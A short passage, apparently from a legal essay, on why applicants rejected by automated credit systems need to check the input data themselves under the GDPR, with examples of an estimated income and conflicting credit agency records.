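Changing the input does not show whether the original data were right. If the lender's program had no record of the applicant's income and filled in €1,900, an applicant who earns €2,500 would mainly need to know that the figure was an estimate. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats checking the data as a separate right under the GDPR. It also held that the regulation's information rules cover personal data generated by a company, which would probably include an estimated income.

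Similarly, if one credit agency reports a debt as unpaid and another reports it as paid, the applicant needs to know whether the lender would have approved the loan without the debt. If so, the applicant can contest the first agency's record without knowing which layers of the network processed it.
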